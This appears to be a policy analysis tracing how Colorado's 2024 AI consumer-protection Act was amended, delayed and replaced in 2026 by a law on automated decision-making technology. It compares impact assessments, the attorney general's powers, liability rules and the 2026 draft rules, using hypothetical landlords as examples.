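
Rodriguez and Titone introduced their amendment bill on April 28, 2025, nine days before the session ended. The bill, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning consumer protections in interactions with artificial intelligence systems*, included provisions favorable to each side.

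The bill would have required deployers' assessments to consider not only discrimination but also barriers for disabled, pregnant and breastfeeding people, deceptive trade practices, and violations of labor and privacy law. Much of this wording came almost unchanged from the coalition's December slides, as did several additions to the consumer notice. The bill did not include the coalition's request that assessment results be published.

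The bill also set a deadline for the first assessment, which the 2024 Act had left unclear. Deployers would have had to complete it before a system's first use or by January 1, 2027, whichever came later, and then renew it yearly. A modification would not have required an extra assessment.

But far fewer systems would have needed an assessment. The duty would have applied only where a system made the decision itself or where people used its output "without meaningful human involvement". A landlord whose manager properly considered each applicant's score and could overrule it would not have had to do an assessment. In December, the coalition had warned that this kind of test would let companies claim a human made the final decision when that person was only rubber-stamping the output.

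The bill was mixed for the attorney general. It would have repealed the duty of reasonable care and the duties of developers and deployers to report discrimination, and those reports would have been the office's best leads. The attorney general could still have requested assessments without showing cause, and the open-records exemption would have stayed. The bill would also have removed the clause that lifted any duty if performing it would violate an evidentiary privilege, and stated instead that complying with the Act waived no privilege. That would have weakened one of the better grounds for refusing a request, although the scope of each privilege would not have changed.

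Small companies would have gained the most. A developer with less than $10 million from outside investors, less than $5 million in annual revenue and less than five years in operation would not have had to publish a website statement or describe how it had evaluated a system. To qualify, it also had to keep its systems to no more than 10,000 consequential decisions a year at first, a cap that fell to 2,500 by 2029. The exemption for deployers would have covered those with fewer than 500 employees at first, but only those with fewer than 100 by April 2029. It is unclear whether exempt deployers would still have had to write impact assessments, because the bill seems to remove assessments from the list of duties the exemption lifted, but the assessment requirement still made an exception for the same companies.

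The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25-318* (2025) records the hearing on May 5. No witness spoke in favor of the bill:

| Position | Witnesses from |
|---|---|
| Opposed | Colorado Technology Association (four speakers), Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce |
| Wanted amendments | TechNet, Information Technology Industry Council, Colorado Bankers Association |
| Neutral | Colorado AFL-CIO |

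*Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protections* (2025), a bill-tracking page from FastDemocracy, lists lobbyist registrations for a few other organizations. Amazon's lobbying firm registered as "amending" the day after the bill appeared. The teachers' union AFT Colorado and the company Acentra, which had three registrations, were "monitoring". The registrations show who hired a lobbyist and the client's general stance, but not what wording the client wanted.

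Morris Saunders testified that Colorado was the only state with such a law and asked legislators to delay it until the end of 2026. The bankers feared that they would have to notify a customer every time they blocked a card payment for suspected fraud. "We gave industry 90% of what they wanted", Forseth said, according to KUNC, while workers still did not know when companies were using AI on them.

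Attorney General Phil Weiser, the only official to whom deployers' impact assessments would be disclosed, suggested that deployers might not need to write these "costly" documents and could simply disclose that they used AI in consequential decisions (Weiser, 2025, *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*). He thought the duty should fall on developers, with startups exempt. He also warned that the obligations on deployers would create a "massive enforcement challenge" for his department, and asked for a year's delay if legislators could not fix the bill in time.

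Legislative analysts had expected the 2024 Act to add only minimal work for Attorney General Weiser's department. His warning was about the amended version, but it suggests that they underestimated the work. It also suggests that his office would have been unlikely to request many assessments from deployers. Moving the duty to developers would at least have given the office fewer companies to watch.

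Rodriguez had planned to offer a shorter delay, to April 2026. After the technology association remained opposed, he asked the committee to shelve his own bill, and it voted 5–2 to do so. Later that day Polis, Weiser, Denver's mayor and three of Colorado's Democrats in Congress asked the legislature to delay the Act until January 2027, but it was too late in the session to pass anything.

### The August special session

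Polis called a special session for August 2025, partly to consider changes to the Act. By then he had backed a Republican effort in Congress to bar states for ten years from regulating AI, as EPIC notes. Weiser was among the 40 attorneys general who opposed it.

Caldara, Chilson and colleagues (2025), a group of free-market advocates that included the head of the trade association NetChoice, asked for "a brief pause" and a narrower law. They argued that existing law already protected consumers in most cases. Consumer Reports' *CR joins allies in explaining what to know about Colorado’s AI law* describes a two-page briefing for legislators in which consumer and labor groups defended the Act and set out the changes they wanted for workers and consumers.

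Senator Mark Baisley, who had sat on the task force, proposed one of several competing bills. It would have repealed the Act, including its assessment requirement, and affirmed that existing consumer protections apply whatever technology a company uses. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25B-008* (2025) shows that a Senate committee stopped the bill on August 21, when a motion to send it forward failed by 2 votes to 3.

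Rodriguez's rival bill, Senate Bill 25B-004, began as an attempt at compromise, meant to simplify the Act and reduce businesses' obligations. More than 50 civil society groups supported it, including CDT, the ACLU of Colorado and AARP Colorado, according to Government Technology's *Colorado Passes Bill Amending Current AI Legislation*. The groups said further delay would leave people unprotected and reward "intransigence" in the negotiations, so they presumably supported the original, substantive draft.

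The talks broke down over which systems to cover and who would be liable when someone misused AI, the news site ArcaMax later reported. Liability is hard to compromise on because a hospital that buys a screening tool, for example, wants the vendor to be liable for the tool's faults, while the vendor does not want to be liable for how the hospital uses it. After the other bills died, legislators passed what the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, in *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, called a "last-minute amendment."

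Polis signed Senate Bill 25B-004 on August 28. It moved the start of the Act from February 1 to June 30, 2026, and changed nothing else, so the open-records exemption and the attorney general's power to request assessments stayed the same. Government Technology's coverage, which uses the name "AI Sunshine Act," is misleading because it describes impact assessments and public risk summaries as though the new law provided for them. Those duties were already in the 2024 Act.

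The law was delayed by five months, but all its protections remained intact. Civil society groups had warned against a delay, while business groups still faced the law they objected to. In October, Polis set up a working group to draft a replacement before the next regular session opened on January 14, 2026.

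## The 2026 replacement, which dropped impact assessments

### From the working group to the signature

Governor Polis's working group produced its proposal in March 2026. Boudjalis, in *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act*, calls it the "KILO draft" and describes a shift from rules on how companies govern their AI systems to rules on what they tell consumers. The draft proposed notices, plain-language explanations, human review and record keeping, starting January 1, 2027. The 2024 Act was still due to take effect on June 30, 2026, so for a few months employers had to prepare for two laws.

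The 2026 Act does not explain why it dropped impact assessments. Its only statement of legislative intent concerns the explanations people receive after an adverse decision. But a year earlier, Attorney General Weiser had suggested that deployers might not need to write assessments, and had warned that supervising deployers would strain his department. He was the only official with a right to read the assessments, so his doubts probably left no one in state government with a clear reason to defend them.

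In April 2026 xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, added to the pressure by suing in federal court to challenge the 2024 Act, and the US Justice Department intervened in the case. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note* (2026) records that on April 27 the court ordered Weiser not to begin enforcing the 2024 Act, "or any legislation amending" it, until he had finished making rules and the court had ruled in the case. The replacement had not yet passed, but the order's wording seems to cover it too. In October, Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was still suspended.

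Senator Rodriguez, who wrote the 2024 Act, also sponsored its replacement. His co-sponsors included Senator Baisley, who had tried to repeal the Act the previous August, and Representatives Titone and Rutinel, who had sponsored the Act in the House. Legislative staff published their fiscal note for the Senate's second reading on May 6, and Polis signed the bill on May 14.

### What changed between the two Acts

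The 2026 Act regulates automated decision-making technology (ADMT), which processes personal data to produce a score, ranking, recommendation or similar output that someone uses to make, guide or assist a decision about a person. Its duties apply when the output "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning that it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Under the 2024 Act, an output only had to assist in the decision and be *capable* of altering the outcome, so companies now have more room to argue that a score made no difference.

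The replacement covers almost the same areas but no longer includes legal services. Most health care providers and health insurers fall outside the main duties except when they make employment decisions, so a Colorado hospital that screens nurses with software is still a deployer.

| Subject | 2024 Act | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination | None |
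| Risk management program | Required | Not required |
| Impact assessment | Yearly, and after major modifications | Not required |
| Discovery of discrimination | Notice to the attorney general within 90 days | No notice |
| Information for the general public | Website summary of systems and risk management | Notice that ADMT is in use |
| Information after an adverse decision | Principal reasons, the system's role, type and source of data | The decision and the system's role within 30 days; details of the system and data on request |
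| Correction and review | Correction of data; appeal with human review where technically feasible | Correction of data; human review where commercially reasonable |
| Deployer's records | Kept until three years after final deployment | Kept until three years after each decision |
| Attorney general's access | Assessment and records within 90 days of a request | No dedicated power |
| Open-records exemption | Covers the policy, assessment and records | None |
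| Small deployers | Fewer than 50 employees: exempt from most duties, on conditions | No exemption |

The 2026 Act drops the term "algorithmic discrimination." Discrimination by algorithm is still illegal under Colorado's older civil rights law, and the Act adds rules on who is liable for it. Courts must divide fault between developer and deployer according to each one's share. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, marketed or contracted for. The Act also voids contract terms that shift one company's liability for its own discriminatory conduct to the other. Negotiations in August 2025 broke down partly over liability, and these clauses look like the compromise that was missing then.

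Plaintiffs may find less evidence, however, because deployers no longer have to write an analysis of discrimination risks that plaintiffs could seek through the courts. Developers must still tell deployers about a system's intended uses, known limitations and types of training data, but the law no longer requires them to describe how they evaluated the system for discrimination.

### What the attorney general can still demand

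The 2026 Act has no equivalent of section 6-1-1703(9), which let the attorney general request an impact assessment without giving a reason. But a violation of the Act is a deceptive trade practice, so the attorney general can use the general investigative powers in the Colorado Consumer Protection Act. Sections 6-1-107 and 6-1-108 of that law allow the office to examine documents and issue subpoenas when it has "cause to believe" that someone has engaged in a deceptive trade practice.

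That threshold closely resembles the "reasonable cause" test that business groups requested in December 2024. The legislature never adopted their amendment, but it gave them much the same result by deleting the attorney general's special power to request impact assessments without a reason. The office can no longer use such requests to compare, for example, twenty landlords and find out which of them has a problem.

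The 2026 Act does, however, loosen confidentiality. It has no open-records exemption for deployers' records, and section 6-1-111 of the Consumer Protection Act lets the attorney general decide whether to open investigation records to the public. The office could still refuse a newspaper's request, but it would be free to grant it, subject to other protections such as those for trade secrets.

The documents will be less revealing. A deployer must keep records "reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance", which may include software version numbers, change logs, and documentation of "material mitigation changes". A company with no duty to test for bias can comply without any test results. The retention period is also shorter for systems used for a long time. A lender that scores borrowers from January 2027 to December 2031 could discard its records of the first decisions in January 2030,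 while the 2024 Act would have required it to keep all its assessments until December 2034.

The Colorado Privacy Act still requires data protection assessments, which the attorney general can request, including for profiling that carries a foreseeable risk of unfair treatment or unlawful disparate impact. *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for the Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Acts* (2026), by EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay, cites the power to request these assessments as a precedent. But the Privacy Act applies only to companies that handle personal data on a fairly large scale, and it does not treat job applicants as consumers, so it will not produce an assessment of the hospital's screening tool.

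### Enforcement and money

Only the attorney general can enforce the 2026 Act, and the maximum penalty is still $20,000 per violation. If the attorney general's office thinks a violation can be fixed, it must notify the company and give it 60 days to do so before suing. The office can skip this step if the violation was knowing or repeated.

EPIC and its allies want the attorney general's office to decide that violations can seldom be cured, because by the time a company fixes its notice, someone else has the apartment or the job. The argument is persuasive when a person lost the chance to correct a false record before the apartment was rented, but weaker when the violation is a missing version number.

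The cure period expires on January 1, 2030. The Act also requires the attorney general to report to legislators each January, beginning in 2028, on how many actions the office has filed and completed, how many cure periods it has offered, and how many companies failed to use them. The 2024 Act required no such reporting. But the reporting duty is in the same subsection as the cure period, and the whole subsection expires on the same date, so the Act as written requires only two reports, in January 2028 and January 2029. Neither has to include how many companies the office investigated or whose records it obtained.

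The Department of Law received $46,190 for the 2026–27 budget year, enough for 0.4 of a full-time position. Colorado Legislative Council Staff assigned that money to writing the rules and budgeted nothing for the following year. They expected enforcement to add "minimally" to the department's workload as complaints came in, almost the same prediction they had made for the 2024 Act.

The attorney general's office now has little besides complaints to rely on, since companies no longer report discrimination or post summaries of their systems.

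### The landlord under the 2026 Act

The hypothetical landlord with 400 employees is still a deployer if its scores affect who gets an apartment. It could give the advance notice through a prominent link near the application form. Within 30 days of a rejection, it would have to tell the applicant what it decided and what part the score played. The applicant could then ask for the system's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of the data. She could correct a mistaken eviction record, but not the score itself, and could ask for a person to reconsider the decision. The landlord could refuse if that review was not commercially reasonable.

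She would not learn from any of this that applicants with limited English score lower on average. She would not have learned it from the 2024 Act's notices either, but the impact assessment that Act required would have made the finding available to the attorney general. Under the 2026 replacement, the landlord might never check for such a gap. If it did, and told a manager to recheck borderline cases, its compliance records might include a note of that change. An investigator who saw the note could ask what prompted it, but would first need cause to open an investigation.

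The landlord with 30 employees loses its exemption. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that the duties apply regardless of an organization's size. The landlord's applicants will get the same notices as other landlords' applicants, but they lose the remote chance of reading an assessment supplied by the vendor.

### What the draft rules would add

The 2026 Act requires the attorney general to adopt rules on adverse-decision notices and consumer rights by January 1, 2027. The office published a draft on August 11. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, a revised version was due by September 23. It appeared on October 6, and the public hearing followed on October 26.

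The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, would give rejected applicants considerably more information than the statute's wording alone requires. Deployers would have to state the principal reasons for a decision, as under the 2024 Act, and "internal standards or policies" would not count as a reason. If a risk score was among the reasons, the notice would have to disclose it. On request, the deployer would also have to name each source of its data, including data brokers. A deployer would be breaking the law if it could not explain how its system had influenced a particular decision.

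The August draft does not require deployers to conduct impact assessments or test for bias. Its closest equivalent is its rules on human review. In one example, a management company declines to renew a tenant's lease because of an automated prediction, although the tenant has always paid on time and broken no rules. The reviewer suspects a malfunction and decides that a meaningful review would require auditing the system. Because the tenant stands to lose housing, the draft presumes that the review is commercially reasonable unless the company proves otherwise. If the audit found a fault, the company would have to correct the system and run the decision again, or have a person consider the tenant's evidence afresh.

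An audit of this kind could uncover a serious defect, but only after someone had received an unfavorable decision and asked for a review. It would also test whether the system worked as intended, and a system can do so while still giving lower scores to people with limited English.

The draft would also require deployers to record every human review, including the reviewer's identity and training, the evidence available, the outcome and a written justification. If the attorney general investigated a landlord and obtained several hundred of these records, investigators might find patterns in them. But the records would cover only people who had asked for a review, and people with limited English may be among the least likely to ask.

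Under the August draft, developers "should" give deployers instructions for monitoring a system, including, where appropriate, analysis of aggregate data. This is the closest the draft comes to group comparisons, and it does not require deployers to make them.

In the same month that Colorado dropped impact assessments for AI in hiring and housing, it adopted a reporting requirement for chatbots. Under a separate law that Polis signed on May 29, companies that run conversational AI services must send the attorney general a yearly report on matters such as how often they refer users to crisis services. The August draft rules also cover chatbots and would let the office demand the supporting documents within 30 days.

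### Objections from business and consumer groups

The US Chamber of Commerce thought the August draft went well beyond the statute. In *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on its behalf to giving specific reasons, disclosing scores and naming data sources, which he said could expose trade secrets and vendor relationships. He also objected to keeping records of human reviews, because detailed written justifications could create "significant unnecessary exposure in future litigation". The candor problem therefore recurs with a much smaller document, and the 2026 Act offers no presumption of reasonable care in return for frankness.

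By contrast, EPIC, CFA and Fairplay asked the department in July, before the draft appeared, to require companies to assess risks before deploying ADMT. They also wanted the advance notice to say whether a system had undergone a Privacy Act assessment and, if so, how the company had weighed the risks. That would have shown consumers part of an assessment's contents, which the 2024 Act did not require of most deployers.

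The August draft adopted neither proposal. The attorney general may make rules "to implement and clarify" the Act, and a rule that revived a duty the legislature had just repealed would have been easy to challenge in court. The proposal about notices seems safer, since companies would only have to disclose an assessment that another law already requires.

The two camps also disagreed about which systems the rules should cover. The August draft offered two possible tests for material influence, one of which covered any output with more than a trifling effect. The Chamber preferred the other, which covered outputs that were a "substantial factor", and the October draft adopted it. But under that draft, an output is presumed to have influenced a decision if it concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the outcome was consistent with it. Companies can rebut the presumption, for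 example by showing that someone independently reviewed substantial information.

Crenshaw (2026) replied that this confuses correlation with causation, since a careful manager may reach the same conclusion as the software for different reasons. That can happen, but only the company knows how much weight its manager gave the score, so it seems fair to ask it for the evidence. The presumption would also make it harder for a deployer to exempt itself quietly, which was a weakness of both the 2024 Act and New York City's law.

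Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that business groups from technology, banking and other industries complained at the hearing about conflicts with existing laws and the short time to comply. The Chamber wanted the duties under the final rules to start at least twelve months after the rules were published. The attorney general's office had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Kara Williams of EPIC testified that many of the draft rules would still let deployers avoid responsibility for harm.

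No final rules appear to have been published by early December 2026. The statutory duties begin on January 1, 2027 regardless. If the federal court's order still stands then, the attorney general cannot enforce those duties until the rules are final and the court has ruled on xAI's challenge. The Act lets nobody else enforce them.
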